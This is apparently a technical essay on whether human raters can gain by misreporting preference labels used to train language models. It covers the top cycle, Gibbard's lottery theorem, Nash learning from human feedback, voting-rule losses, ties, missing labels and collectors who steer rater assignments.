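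Brandt and Lederer must still show that the winners always include the whole top cycle. They prove this directly when the top cycle has at most three members. For larger top cycles, they take a smallest possible counterexample and adjust its majorities until each contest inside the cycle has a margin of exactly two votes, which leads to a contradiction. They then show that a rule whose winners always include the top cycle must return a dominant set, ignore the size of the margins and be robust.

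### Small panels and few responses

The uniqueness results assume that a rule works for panels of any size. A developer who gives every prompt to exactly five raters does not need this, so she has more options. A margin of 5 then always means unanimity, so she can tell from the margins which alternatives are unanimously dominated. The rule that returns all the other alternatives is strategyproof and, for a fixed panel, pairwise. It need not return a dominant set, and Lederer observes that it tends to return many winners. Bordes's procedure, which removes the unanimously dominated alternatives before computing the top cycle, also becomes pairwise on a fixed panel and is at least as decisive as the top cycle.

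Brandt and Lederer describe two ways to restore their results for fixed panels. The first considers only rules that depend only on the direction of majorities, for which m² + 2 raters are enough with m alternatives. With four responses that is 18 raters, far more than most prompts receive. The second limits the largest margin to a number c of at least two and needs cm² + 2 raters, or 34 for four responses when c is 2.

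Another exception is the uncovered set, which is strategyproof when there are at most four alternatives and no majority contest is tied, as happens when an odd number of raters label every pair. The uncovered set contains the alternatives that can reach every other alternative through at most two majority wins. In the earlier example with four responses, C can reach B only through D and A, which takes three wins, so the uncovered set is A, B and D. It omits C, the unanimously dominated response. With four alternatives and no ties, the uncovered set differs from the top cycle only when the top cycle contains all four, and it then omits exactly one. The uncovered set is not strategyproof with five or more alternatives.

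These exceptions affect only the claim that nothing beats the top cycle. The proof that raters cannot get a better set from it by misreporting holds for any number of raters and alternatives, as long as each rater strictly prefers one alternative in every pair.

### Raters who can compare more sets

In 1977, Jerry Kelly proposed a more cautious comparison than Fishburn's, under which a rater prefers one set to another only if she likes every member of the first at least as much as every member of the second. It describes a rater who knows nothing about the final selection and does not even assume that the same chairperson or the same weights would apply to both sets. For a rater who prefers a to b to c, Kelly's comparison leaves {a, b} and {a, b, c} unranked, since the selection might yield b from the smaller set and a from the larger. It ranks 14 of the 21 pairs. Because fewer changes in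 the outcome count as gains, more rules are strategyproof. Lederer lists the uncovered set among them for raters with strict rankings.

If raters can compare more sets, the impossibility returns. *Strategic manipulability without resoluteness or shared beliefs* (Duggan and Schwartz, 2000) generalised the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem with almost no restriction on ties or on what raters believe about them. It considers optimists, who judge a set by its best member, and pessimists, who judge it by its worst. When there are at least three alternatives, any rule that treats all raters alike and allows each alternative to win will sometimes let an optimist or a pessimist gain by lying, unless the winners always include every rater's favourite.

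The top cycle does not always include every rater's favourite, and both optimists and pessimists can gain by misreporting. Rater 5 in the example above gains if she is a pessimist, because the worst winner changes from a to c. An optimist can gain by creating a cycle. Suppose three raters hold the rankings abc, bac and cba, so that b beats both a and c and wins alone. If the first rater reports acb, then c beats b, b beats a and a beats c, each by two to one. Now a, b and c all win, including her favourite, a. The Fishburn comparison does not count this as a gain because her least favourite, c, also wins.

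Lederer considers the assumptions behind such impossibility theorems hard to motivate in practice. But pessimism may be more plausible for preference labels than for elections, because a rater who mainly wants to keep a model from giving a dangerous response could reasonably judge a set of winners by its most dangerous member.

Zhou and Ching (2002), in *Multi-valued strategy-proof social choice rules*, kept the Fishburn comparison but adopted the strong form of strategyproofness. This form requires the honest result to be at least as good as every result a lie could produce, so a rule fails if a lie can produce a result incomparable to the honest one. Only dictatorships and rules that always return the same set regardless of the votes pass this test. The top cycle fails it because rater 5's lie in the example produces an incomparable result.

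Brandt and Lederer nevertheless prove more about the top cycle than the absence of Fishburn gains. If a lie removes some winners and adds others, the rater honestly prefers every alternative that drops out to every alternative that comes in. To see why, suppose x drops out and y comes in. Before the lie, x beat y because x was in the top cycle and y was not. After the lie, y beats x. Only this rater changed her labels, so she must have withdrawn support from x, and she therefore honestly prefers x to y. If some winners drop out while others stay, she prefers at least one that drops out to at least one that stays. If new winners join old ones, she prefers at least one of the old ones to at least one new one.

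A lie that changes the result therefore always leaves the rater worse off in some respect. Brandt and Lederer express this as a comparison under which the honest result is at least as good as the result of any lie. However, the comparison is weak enough to hold in both directions at once. For rater 5, {a, b, c} is at least as good as {c} because she prefers b to c, and {c} is at least as good as {a, b, c} because she prefers c to a. Under the stronger guarantee, she would lose something by lying, but she may still think it is worth it to get rid of a, especially if she knows how the developer will choose among a, b and c.

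## From a set of winners to one trained model

The top cycle may return three responses to a prompt, but the model can give a user only one at a time. The developer therefore needs a final selection to turn the set of winners into the behaviour she trains. Brandt and Lederer leave this step outside the voting rule and require only that it not depend on the votes. Whether raters have a reason to be honest then depends largely on what they know or guess about the final selection.

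### A lie that pays under a fair lottery

Suppose rater 1 ranks three responses ABC, rater 2 ranks them CAB, and rater 3 ranks them BAC. A beats both B and C two to one, so it is the only winner. If rater 3 instead reports BCA, she changes only her label on A and C, but C now beats A two to one. A still beats B and B still beats C, so the three responses form a cycle and all of them win.

By lying, rater 3 gives up the certainty of her second choice, A, for a chance of her favourite, B, and a risk of her least favourite, C. The Fishburn comparison does not rank these two results, so the lie does not count as a gain under the strategyproofness theorem. But suppose B is worth 1 to her, A 0.3 and C 0, and the developer draws one of the winners with equal chances. Lying then gives her an expected value of (1 + 0.3 + 0)/3, or about 0.433, which is more than the 0.3 she gets by being honest.

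Writing u(A), u(B) and u(C) for the three values, she gains under a uniform draw if

(u(A) + u(B) + u(C))/3 > u(A), which simplifies to u(A) < (u(B) + u(C))/2

The rater benefits from lying whenever A is worth less to her than the average of B and C. If B is worth 1 and C is worth 0, she benefits whenever A is worth less than 0.5.

A final selection with other odds changes the condition. Let q(B) and q(C) be the probabilities she gives to B and C if all three responses win. She gains if

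q(B) × (u(B) − u(A)) > q(C) × (u(A) − u(C))

The left side is her expected benefit from getting B instead of A, and the right side is her expected loss from getting C instead of A. With the values above, she expects to gain by lying unless she thinks C is at least 7/3 times as likely as B.

Rater 3 also has to know something about the other labels. If rater 1 had reported ACB, A would still win if rater 3 labelled honestly, but her lie would make C, which is worth 0 to her, the sole winner. If she is unsure whether rater 1 will report ABC or ACB, then under a uniform draw she gains on average from lying only if she gives ABC a probability above 0.3/0.433, or about 69 per cent.

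### Ways to choose among the winners

The simplest way to choose among the winners is a fixed priority order. The developer lists the responses before collecting any labels, then uses whichever winner is highest on the list. If B comes first, rater 3's lie gets her B for certain and raises her value from 0.3 to 1. If A comes first, the lie changes nothing, and if C comes first, it gives her the worst response.

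Changing the priority order only changes who can gain by lying. Whichever of the three responses comes first, we can label it B and give three raters the rankings above, and one of them can then get B chosen by lying. This follows from the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which applies because adding a priority order turns the top cycle into a single-winner rule under which any response can win and no rater is a dictator.

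With a uniform draw, the developer can either draw one of the three winners and train the model to give it, or train the model to give each winner a third of the time. Both are worth 0.433 to rater 3 if she cares about the average response. The developer can keep the result of a single draw secret until deployment, but in the second case anyone can estimate the model's odds by sending it the same prompt a few hundred times.

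The developer could also pick her favorite winner, like the chairperson in Brandt and Lederer's first justification of the Fishburn comparison. Rater 3's incentive to lie then depends on how well Rater 3 can predict the developer's taste. Rater 3 may know the developer's earlier models or published guidelines. If these suggest the developer likes B at least as much as C, Rater 3 has a good reason to lie.

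The developer should not consult the labels when choosing among the winners. In the earlier example with rankings abc, abc, cab, cab and bca, all three responses win. If the developer picks the winner with the highest Borda score, the choice is a, which rater 5 likes least. If rater 5 reports cba instead, c wins alone. She prefers c to a, so she can tell from her ranking alone that she gains by misreporting, without weighing any odds.

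A developer who uses RLHF might prefer to give a reward of 1 to each response in the top cycle and 0 to every other response. RLHF then boosts every winner by the same factor, so the winners' probabilities relative to one another stay the same as in the original model. With strong training, the losing responses have almost no probability, and each winner's probability is close to its original probability divided by the winners' total original probability.

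This is the lottery in Brandt and Lederer's second justification, with weights taken from the original model. Suppose the original model gives A 20 per cent of the time, B 50 per cent and C 10 per cent. After rater 3's lie, the trained model gives A 25 per cent of the time, B 62.5 per cent and C 12.5 per cent, which is worth 0.7 to her. If the original model instead gave B 10 per cent of the time and C 50 per cent, the lie would be worth only 0.2 to her, and she would do better to be honest. She can find out which case applies if she has access to the original model.

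Weaker training gives raters another reason to lie. Suppose a rater prefers response P to Q and Q to R, and the original model gives P 60 per cent of the time, Q 39 per cent and R 1 per cent. Q and R both beat P, and Q beats R by a single vote, so Q wins. With a training strength β of 2, the reward multiplies the winner's odds by e², or about 7.4, and the trained model gives Q 83 per cent of the time and P 17 per cent. If the rater marks R over Q, R wins. The original model gives R so rarely that the reward has little effect, so the trained model gives P 56 per cent of the time, Q 37 per cent and R 7 per cent.

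Her favourite response becomes more than three times as common. If P is worth 1 to her and R is worth 0, she gains as long as Q is worth less than about 0.85. The Fishburn comparison ranks Q alone above R alone for her, so this lie counts as a loss under the theorem. But the theorem assumes the outcome comes from the set of winners, and a weakly trained model often gives losing responses too.

### Why a sealed draw does not help

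Keeping the final selection secret does not remove the incentive to lie if raters know the odds. Suppose the developer draws a priority order at random before the raters start and keeps it secret until all the labels are in. Rater 3 cannot know which response heads the list, but if she knows that every order was equally likely, she knows that each response has one chance in three of coming first. Those odds are all she needs to decide whether to lie, and her lie is still worth 0.433.

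The developer could also hide the odds by using secret weights, but Rater 3 can still guess at them. If she has no reason to expect a larger weight on C than on B, she will probably treat the two as equally likely. She then gains under the same condition as in a uniform draw.

If the secret weights are 1 for A, 1 for B and 8 for C, the lie is worth only 0.13 to rater 3. That possibility keeps her honest if, as Brandt and Lederer assume, she lies only when she gains under all possible weights. A rater who averages over the possible weights may still lie.

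The guarantee therefore holds only if the final selection does not depend on the labels and raters either cannot assign probabilities to its outcome or will not act on those probabilities. A developer can easily meet the first condition but has much less control over the second, which depends on how raters think.

### Gibbard's theorem on lotteries

Once raters do put odds on the final selection, no choice of odds can make the top cycle strategyproof. This follows from a theorem in Gibbard (1977), *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*. The theorem covers every system that uses voters' rankings to give each alternative a probability of winning, including systems that select a set of winners by vote and then one of them by lottery. A voter can manipulate such a system if, for some rankings and some values that fit her true ranking, a false ranking gives her a higher expected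 value than the true one.

Gibbard proved that every strategyproof system of this kind is a lottery over simpler systems, each of which is either unilateral or duple. In a unilateral system, only one voter's ranking has any effect. In a duple system, only two particular alternatives can ever win. He gave three examples, which he called unattractive:

- Put all the ballots in a hat, draw one, and choose its first-ranked alternative.
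- Put the names of the alternatives in a hat, draw two, and hold a majority vote between them.
- Toss a coin to decide which of these two methods to use.

With at least three raters and three alternatives, the top cycle followed by a lottery cannot be a mixture of this kind. It chooses a Condorcet winner with probability 1, so every system in the mixture would have to choose the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Neither duple nor unilateral systems can do this. A duple system that can only choose A or B fails when C is the Condorcet winner. A unilateral system that depends only on rater 1's ranking fails because the other raters can make either A or B the Condorcet winner while that ranking stays the same.

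The argument does not depend on the odds of the lottery, so it applies to uniform draws, weighted draws and draws that depend on the labels. It also applies to every other method that always chooses the Condorcet winner when there is one. Under each of these methods, some rater on some panel can gain by lying. The theorem does not establish how often this happens.

Gibbard also showed that, with at least three alternatives, a strategyproof system that never chooses a unanimously dominated alternative must be a lottery over dictatorships. It picks a rater at random and chooses her favourite. The strategyproof rule that Wojtowicz and colleagues found as a limit of pooled RLHF is similar.

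Gibbard's theorem assumes that raters may submit any rankings at all. *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* (Brandt, Lederer and Tausch, 2023) studies the case where rankings are restricted so that there is always a Condorcet winner. Choosing that winner is then strategyproof, even for raters who maximise expected value. If a rater's lie changes the winner from x to y, it must have reversed the majority between them. She can do that only if she honestly prefers x, so the lie leaves her worse off.

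Cycles are rare in real elections, but this is less reassuring than it seems because a lie can create one. Rater 3's panel has a Condorcet winner when everyone is honest, and she benefits from lying because her lie creates a cycle. Preventing this would require cycles to be impossible even after a lie, which a developer who accepts whatever labels raters submit cannot ensure. Brandt, Lederer and Tausch also show that, with an odd number of voters, the condition can be relaxed only slightly. If a larger range of rankings is allowed and it meets a mild technical requirement, lotteries over dictatorships are the only strategyproof systems under which every alternative can win for certain.

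### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback, a training method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2024, comes close to the top cycle. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, a neural network that takes two responses and estimates the share of raters who prefer the first. A preference model can represent a majority cycle, which a reward model cannot do because its scores always put responses in a consistent order.

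Training then takes the form of a game between two copies of the language model. Each gives a response to the same prompt, and its payoff is the share of raters who prefer its response to the other's. The developer looks for a Nash equilibrium, in which neither copy can do better by changing its policy. The resulting policy π solves

max over π, min over π′ of P(π beats π′)

where P(π beats π′) is the average share of raters who prefer a response from π to one from π′. At the equilibrium, no opposing policy can win more than half of the raters on average.

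Liu and colleagues proved that, if no contest is tied, the trained model always gives the Condorcet winner when there is one, and otherwise mixes at least three responses. Like the other results here on Nash learning, this one assumes training without the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the equilibrium gives each response a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. If all three margins are equal, the model gives each response a third of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors.

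Voting theorists have known this solution for decades as maximal lotteries, as Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) point out in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) traces maximal lotteries to Germain Kreweras in 1965 and to Peter Fishburn, who rediscovered them in 1984. For a short list of responses, a developer can compute the probabilities directly with linear programming.

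Liu and colleagues also proved that, when there are no ties, Nash learning is Smith consistent, meaning that the trained model gives only responses from the top cycle. Shi and colleagues then asked which other payoffs preserve this property. If t is the share of raters who prefer a copy's response, the developer can pay that copy f(t) instead of t. Assuming that no contest is tied and that f is continuous at 1/2, they proved that the method is Smith consistent exactly when

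f(t) + f(1 − t) = 2f(1/2) for every t, and f(t) < f(1/2) for every t below 1/2

Under the first condition, whatever one copy gains relative to a tie, the other loses. Under the second, losing the majority gives a lower payoff than a tie. Many payoffs meet both conditions, including log(t/(1 − t)). If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula, this payoff is the difference between the two responses' scores, and the game reduces to ordinary RLHF.

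Real preference models may violate the first condition. A network might estimate that 60 per cent of raters prefer A to B when A comes first in its input, and that 55 per cent prefer B to A when B comes first. Shi and colleagues note that several preference models in use do not guarantee that the two shares add up to 100 per cent, so the trained model may give responses outside the top cycle.

Smith consistency does not require the model to use every member of the top cycle, and this can be an advantage. In the earlier example with four responses and five raters, the top cycle included C even though every rater preferred B to C. Nash learning gives A 60 per cent of the time, B and D 20 per cent of the time each, and never gives C.

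Neither Liu and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues prove anything about strategyproofness, and Nash learning is not strategyproof. If rater 3 in the three-rater example is honest, the trained model always gives A. If she lies, all three margins equal 1 and the model gives each response a third of the time. Lying therefore raises her expected value from 0.3 to 0.433, just as it does under a uniform draw.

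Under Nash learning, a rater can also gain by misreporting without changing the set of winners, because the model's probabilities depend on the size of the majorities. Suppose five raters report ABC, BCA, CAB, CAB and BAC. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by three to two, so the model gives each response a third of the time. If the last rater reports BCA instead of BAC, C beats A by four to one. The top cycle is unchanged, but the probability of B is proportional to the margin of C over A, which has risen from 1 to 3. The model now gives B, the last rater's first choice, 60 per cent of the time and A and C 20 per cent each.

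The rater gets her favourite, B, more often and her least favourite, C, less often, so she gains no matter how strongly she prefers one response to another. She would have gained nothing from the same lie under the top cycle with a uniform draw.

A developer can block this lie with a payoff that depends only on which response the majority prefers, for example 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 1/2 for a tie. This payoff jumps at 1/2, so the condition above does not cover it, but Shi and colleagues show that it is also Smith consistent. With this payoff, the last rater's false label leaves the probabilities at a third each. The lie in the three-rater example still works, and Gibbard's theorem implies that no payoff can remove every chance to gain by lying if the method always chooses the Condorcet winner.

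These opportunities may be common where cycles occur. *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (2022) considers voters who prefer one lottery to another if it is more likely to give them the better outcome. When every alternative loses to at least one other, such voters can manipulate maximal lotteries for most combinations of rankings, although taking part never leaves them worse off than abstaining. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) also notes that conventional preference-learning algorithms are not strictly strategyproof, and instead limits how much a group can gain in equilibrium by misreporting.

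### Losses that imitate voting rules

Some developers may prefer to keep the reward model and change the loss, which is the quantity that fitting minimises. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) presents losses that imitate the Copeland rule and the Kemeny rule instead of the Borda count. The Kemeny rule chooses the ranking that disagrees with the fewest labels.

Their loss for the Kemeny rule is easy to follow. For a label that prefers one response to another, let d be the score of the preferred response minus the score of the other. The loss is

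1 / (1 + e^(d/τ))

where τ is a positive number that controls the smoothing. When τ is small, the loss is close to 0 if the scores agree with the label and close to 1 if they disagree, so the total loss roughly counts disagreements. The Bradley-Terry loss, by contrast, keeps growing as the scores disagree more strongly with a label. An and colleagues proved that as τ shrinks to zero, the fitted scores approach a Kemeny ranking, or the best ranking that the reward model can represent.

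The result for the Copeland rule is weaker. For a single pair of responses, the loss gives the majority's choice the higher score. As the smoothing vanishes, a response's Copeland score becomes its wins minus its losses, where a response beats another if its fitted score is higher, whether or not most raters prefer it. When the majority preferences form a cycle, at least one of these wins must contradict the majority, because scores cannot form a cycle.

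An and colleagues tested the losses on artificial preferences over five, seven or nine alternatives, with a separate score for each alternative. The Kemeny loss came much closer to the Kemeny ranking than the Bradley-Terry loss did. The Copeland loss reliably found the Copeland winner when the majorities were stable but was sensitive to near-ties. When the labels came from a mixture of groups with different preferences, the Kemeny loss always respected the Condorcet winner, while the Bradley-Terry loss often failed to.

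A real reward model's shared parameters may prevent it from representing the ranking that would minimize the loss. For the Bradley-Terry loss and many similar ones, Hollender and Kraiczy construct a case in which the fitted model gives one alternative a higher score than another that all three voters prefer to it. The two alternatives are nearly identical, so the comparison between them hardly affects the total loss, and the other comparisons, on which the voters disagree, determine the scores. The same problem can occur with more flexible models, including polynomial reward functions of any fixed degree and some small neural networks.

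None of this work shows that raters have no reason to lie. An and colleagues prove no result about strategyproofness, and their experiments include no raters who misreport. A loss that imitates a voting rule well will also reproduce that rule's opportunities for lying. In the example with rankings abc, abc, cab, cab and bca, the Kemeny rankings abc and cab tie. If rater 5 reports cba instead of bca, only cab remains. She prefers c to a, so she gains even under the Fishburn comparison. The Copeland rule does not always return a dominant set, so Brandt and Lederer's first theorem implies that raters can sometimes gain by lying under it too.

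An and Du acknowledge that learned voting rules remain open to manipulation in principle. They suggest measuring how often attacks succeed when only a few voters lie, and training the rule on such attacks to make them succeed less often. They list robustness to realistic coalitions of voters as an open problem. To imitate the top cycle, a developer would also need losses for rules that return several winners or a lottery, which An and colleagues leave to future work.

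## Ties, missing labels and prompts with only two responses

The strategyproofness theorem assumes that every rater strictly ranks all the alternatives on one fixed list. Few public preference datasets meet this assumption. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares its dataset, Community Alignment, with two earlier ones, HH and PRISM, which have one rater per prompt. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset of 40,476 response pairs, each with three to five raters. MultiPref, which *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reanalysed, has four raters for each of 10,461 pairs.

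OpenAI's *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) is closest to what the theorem requires. About 1,000 people ranked four responses to each of up to 20 prompts. The crowd ranking orders responses by their average position across raters, which amounts to the Borda count.

| Dataset | What a rater does | Raters per prompt | Can she mark a tie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Compares two responses | 1 | Yes |
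| HelpSteer3-Preference | Compares two responses | 3 to 5 | No |
| MultiPref | Compares two responses | 4 | Yes |
| Community Alignment | Picks the best of four | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | No |
| CoVal | Ranks four responses | About 17 | Yes |

Raters often mark ties when they can. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors compare responses from two anonymous models. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate of 11.4 per cent across the site's well-sampled pairs of models. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) reports that ties make up 30 to 40 per cent of votes in three datasets of this kind. At *RSI Arena* (2026), a four-day event, 159 of 1,291 valid votes were ties and another 129 were for "both are bad".

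### Two responses

With two responses, the top cycle is majority rule, and both responses win if the numbers are equal. Raters have no reason to lie under majority rule, and indifferent raters have nothing to gain from any label. This holds however a tie is broken, as long as the method doesn't depend on the labels, because a false label can turn a win for the rater's preferred response into a tie or a loss, but never the reverse. For datasets with only two responses per prompt, the top cycle therefore adds nothing to a majority count.

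The developer can still break this guarantee when she cleans the data. HelpSteer3-Preference lets raters mark "neither response is valid", and Wang and colleagues discard a pair if even one rater does so. A rater who prefers x but expects y to win can use this option to remove the pair from the training data, which the rater may well prefer to a label for y.

The other filters in HelpSteer3-Preference give a lone dissenter similar power even when the dissenter reports honestly. Raters grade each pair from −3 to 3, with no zero. Wang and colleagues keep the three grades that agree most, drop the pair if these differ by more than 2, and otherwise round their average to the nearest whole number. If the three grades favour different responses and pass this filter, they must be a mix of −1 and 1, so their average rounds to 0. Wang and colleagues exclude such pairs from reward-model training. A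 pair with only three raters is therefore used in that training only if all three prefer the same response.

A harder problem is that the reward model applies what it learns from labels on one prompt to other prompts. Suppose a very simple reward model learns a single number w, the amount that including a warning adds to a response's score. Three raters compare answers to one medical question with and without a warning. One prefers the warning and another prefers no warning. The third prefers the warning here but finds warnings tiresome in recipes and travel tips, which she asks for far more often. If she labels honestly, two of the three labels favour the warning, w is about 0.69, and strong training on this reward makes the language model add warnings everywhere. If she instead chooses the response without the warning, w is about −0.69 and the warnings disappear, which she prefers overall.

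Majority rule was strategyproof for the medical question, but the rater cares about the whole model, and her label affected all of it. The effect would be weaker in a real reward model, which can distinguish medicine from cooking, but it would not vanish, because a reward model is useful only if labels on some prompts affect its scores on others. The theorem does not cover this influence across prompts.

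### Raters who are indifferent

With three responses, a rater who likes two of them equally can gain by misreporting under the top cycle. Suppose rater 1 ranks the responses acb and rater 2 ranks them cba. Rater 3 likes a and b equally and places c last. If all the raters are honest, a ties with b, a beats c, and c beats b, with both wins by two to one. Each response can reach the others, so all three win.

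If rater 3 falsely reports that she prefers a to b, then a beats both its rivals and wins alone. This eliminates c, and she loses nothing because she likes a and b equally. She therefore gains under any final selection that might have picked c. This is a gain even under Kelly's comparison, the most cautious one.

The proof for strict preferences relies on a rater's honest label already supporting whichever alternative she prefers. Rater 3's honest label on a and b supports neither, so she can use that pair to affect what happens to c. A false label from an indifferent rater moves the margin by one vote instead of two, so it matters only if the other raters are tied or one vote apart, which is common on a panel of three or five.

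Removing the tie button does not solve the problem. Rater 3 must then choose between a and b, and she can choose a because of how that choice affects c, though her label is arguably not false.

Brandt, Bullinger and Lederer (2021), in *On the Indecisiveness of Kelly-Strategyproof Social Choice Functions*, proved that no other rule based only on the direction of majorities avoids this. If there are at least three alternatives and three voters, some of whom may be indifferent, no such rule is strategyproof in Kelly's sense and also allows each alternative to win alone. They first show that the rule would have to choose the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. For three raters and three responses, the rest of the argument can be put as follows:

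1. In the example above, the rule cannot include c among the winners. If it did, rater 3 could report abc and make a win alone.
2. Now suppose rater 2 is the indifferent one, with c first and a and b tied below it, while rater 3 reports bac. The majorities are the same as before, so c still does not win.
3. Suppose rater 2 reports cba instead. If c won now, the indifferent rater 2 in step 2 could have gained by reporting cba. So c loses here as well, although b beats a, a beats c and c beats b in a perfect cycle.
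4. If rater 2's true ranking is cba, she can make b the Condorcet winner by reporting bac. To leave her no reason to do so, the rule must already return b alone.

Nothing distinguishes b from the other two responses in this cycle, so the same argument with the names rotated shows that the rule must return a alone, which is a contradiction.

Brandt, Bullinger and Lederer also consider rules that count the raters on each side of every pair, which distinguishes a five-to-nothing win from a six-to-one win. Even these rules are restricted if they are strategyproof and never return a response when some raters prefer another and no rater has the opposite preference. Their winners must always include at least one favourite of every rater. One such rule, described in the discussion of small panels, returns every undominated response and remains strategyproof even when some raters are indifferent.

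Brandt, Bullinger and Lederer cite a 2019 result that no voter can gain in Kelly's sense by abstaining under the top cycle, even if voters are indifferent between some alternatives. Rater 3 in the example therefore has no reason to withhold her honest labels, although she does have a reason to add a false one.

A rater who votes for a tie may not be indifferent, though. She may find both responses excellent or be unable to tell which is better. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* found that rating systems predicted vote outcomes 1 to 3 per cent more accurately when they ignored draws, which casts doubt on treating a draw as evidence that two models are equally good.

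"Both are bad" is even less stable. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes on pairs of models that did not change. In fourteen pairs that visitors judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent. The additional "both are bad" votes replaced decisive ones, but in 2024 the stronger model's share of the remaining decisive votes showed no trend. This is reassuring for a rule that uses only the direction of each majority.

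Developers handle ties in different ways. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) removes all of them from its 6,858 comparisons of websites. Dropping a tie and giving each side half a vote are equivalent for the top cycle, because both leave the same margin. Other conventions can matter a great deal. Jha compared the majority label of two experts with that of two crowdworkers on each MultiPref pair. If a split between two raters counts as a tie, the experts and the crowdworkers pick opposite winners on 2.5 per cent of the pairs. If a split counts as a win for the first response, they do so on 29.8 per cent.

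### Missing labels

Missing labels are less of a problem in theory if raters have strict preferences and the developer decides in advance who labels which pairs. She then computes each majority from the raters assigned to that pair. Brandt and Lederer show that the top cycle is strategyproof if the result between x and y depends only on how raters compare those two, and a rater who moves x above y never hurts x in that contest. Both conditions hold under a fixed assignment, so the top cycle of these partial majorities is still strategyproof.

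The guarantee fails if a rater's preferences determine which pairs she labels. This happens in Community Alignment, where raters pick the best of four responses. Each pick yields three labels, which compare the chosen response with each of the others but don't compare the rejected responses with each other. The majority margin of x over y is then the number of raters who picked x minus the number who picked y. These margins cannot form a cycle, and the top cycle consists of the responses with the most picks.

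That is plurality rule, under which rater 5 gained by misreporting in the earlier example with rankings abc, abc, cab, cab and bca. A developer who wants the top cycle's guarantee must either ask raters to rank all four responses, as OpenAI did for CoVal, or choose herself which pairs each rater compares.

Whoever collects the labels must also avoid using early ones to decide which pairs to compare next. Suppose she compares A with B, then compares the winner with C and selects the winner of that comparison. Three raters rank the responses ABC, BCA and CAB. If all are honest, A beats B and then loses to C, the first rater's least favourite. If the first rater instead marks B over A, B advances and beats C, giving that rater her second choice. Platforms often adapt in a similar way to reduce the number of labels they need. On its third day, *RSI Arena* began sending more comparisons to models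 with close ratings.

Even with a fixed assignment, missing labels can prevent the top cycle from ruling out any response. A pair that nobody has labelled has a margin of zero, which counts as a tie. Suppose all raters rank four responses ABCD, but the developer collects labels only for A against B, B against C, and C against D. A and D then tie, so D can reach A, and A can reach D through B and C. All four responses therefore win, although the raters agree completely. For A to win alone, the developer needs labels on all three pairs that include A.

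### Small panels and misread majorities

A few labels on each pair may be enough to name a winner but not enough to name it reliably. Suppose 60 per cent of all potential raters prefer x to y and the developer chooses three of them at random. The probability that at least two prefer y is

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352

so she misreads the majority about 35 per cent of the time. With nine raters, the corresponding sum over five or more votes for y is about 27 per cent. It takes about 65 raters to bring the error down to 5 per cent.

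Errors on different pairs can combine to create majority cycles. Suppose 60 per cent of potential raters rank three responses ABC and 40 per cent rank them CBA. If the same three raters label every pair, the majority result is always one of these two rankings, and A wins alone 65 per cent of the time. If a different panel of three labels each pair, A wins alone 42 per cent of the time, and the majorities form a cycle 23 per cent of the time. With separate panels of nine, A wins alone 54 per cent of the time, but the majorities still form a cycle 20 per cent of the time. A developer who can afford only a few raters per prompt would do better to have each of them label all the pairs.

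These calculations assume that raters have stable preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 68 per cent of cases. Labels also depend on who the raters are. Jha found that the two experts disagreed on 50.1 per cent of MultiPref pairs. On the 2,885 pairs where the experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2 per cent of the time.

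The strategyproofness proof still holds when other raters make errors, but a small panel gives each rater more influence. In the 60–40 case, a rater on a panel of three is pivotal whenever the other two disagree, which happens 48 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for a rater on a panel of nine. Where raters can benefit from misreporting, as they can when they are indifferent or under a known final selection, small panels may give them more opportunities to do so.

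### Who assigns the pairs

Whoever assigns raters to responses can also influence the result, even if every rater labels honestly. In *Feedback Gerrymandering*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) study a collector who uses raters' past judgments to decide which items they label. In their example, Alice tends to label health answers unsafe more often than Bob does, and the reverse is true for political answers. If the collector gives Alice the health answer and Bob the political one, both answers are more likely to be labelled unsafe than under the opposite assignment.

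One of their theorems applies directly to majority contests. In its three-alternative case, 27 people together prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each by 15 to 12. Each person compares one pair, and nine people compare each pair. A collector who knows their preferences can decide the winner of each contest by choosing who compares which pair. The top cycle could then be A alone, C alone or all three, even though everyone is honest and has the same workload.

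A real collector has to predict people's judgments. Liu, Guo and Conitzer tested how well this works on DICES, a dataset in which people judged the safety of chatbot conversations. In each of two splits of the data, 104 people each judged three of 104 training items, with three people per item. The collector had everyone's judgments of 100 other items and chose the assignment of people to items with the most predicted "unsafe" judgments, while keeping workloads, panel sizes and the gender balance of each panel fixed. A small language model then learned from the average judgments and rated new items.

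In the first split, the model labelled 15.64 per cent of the new items unsafe when the assignments ignored past judgments, and 72.37 per cent when the collector steered them. In the second split, the share rose from 0 to 5.02 per cent. All the judgments were truthful and the training procedure was the same. With a different language model, the share rose by 37 and 2.4 percentage points in the two splits. The size of the effect evidently depends heavily on the items and the people. In a larger design with 144 people who each judged nine items, the estimated increase was 6.1 points, with a 95 per cent interval that included zero.

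The second experiment used 48 people's ratings of hazards in videos, on a 100-point scale. Steering raised the trained model's average score by 3.58 points or lowered it by 3.46, depending on what the collector wanted. To find out why steering worked, Liu, Guo and Conitzer kept each person's past ratings but shuffled which videos they belonged to. The 7.04-point gap between the models steered up and down disappeared. Knowing who was generally strict was therefore not enough, and the collector also needed to know what kinds of content each person objected to.

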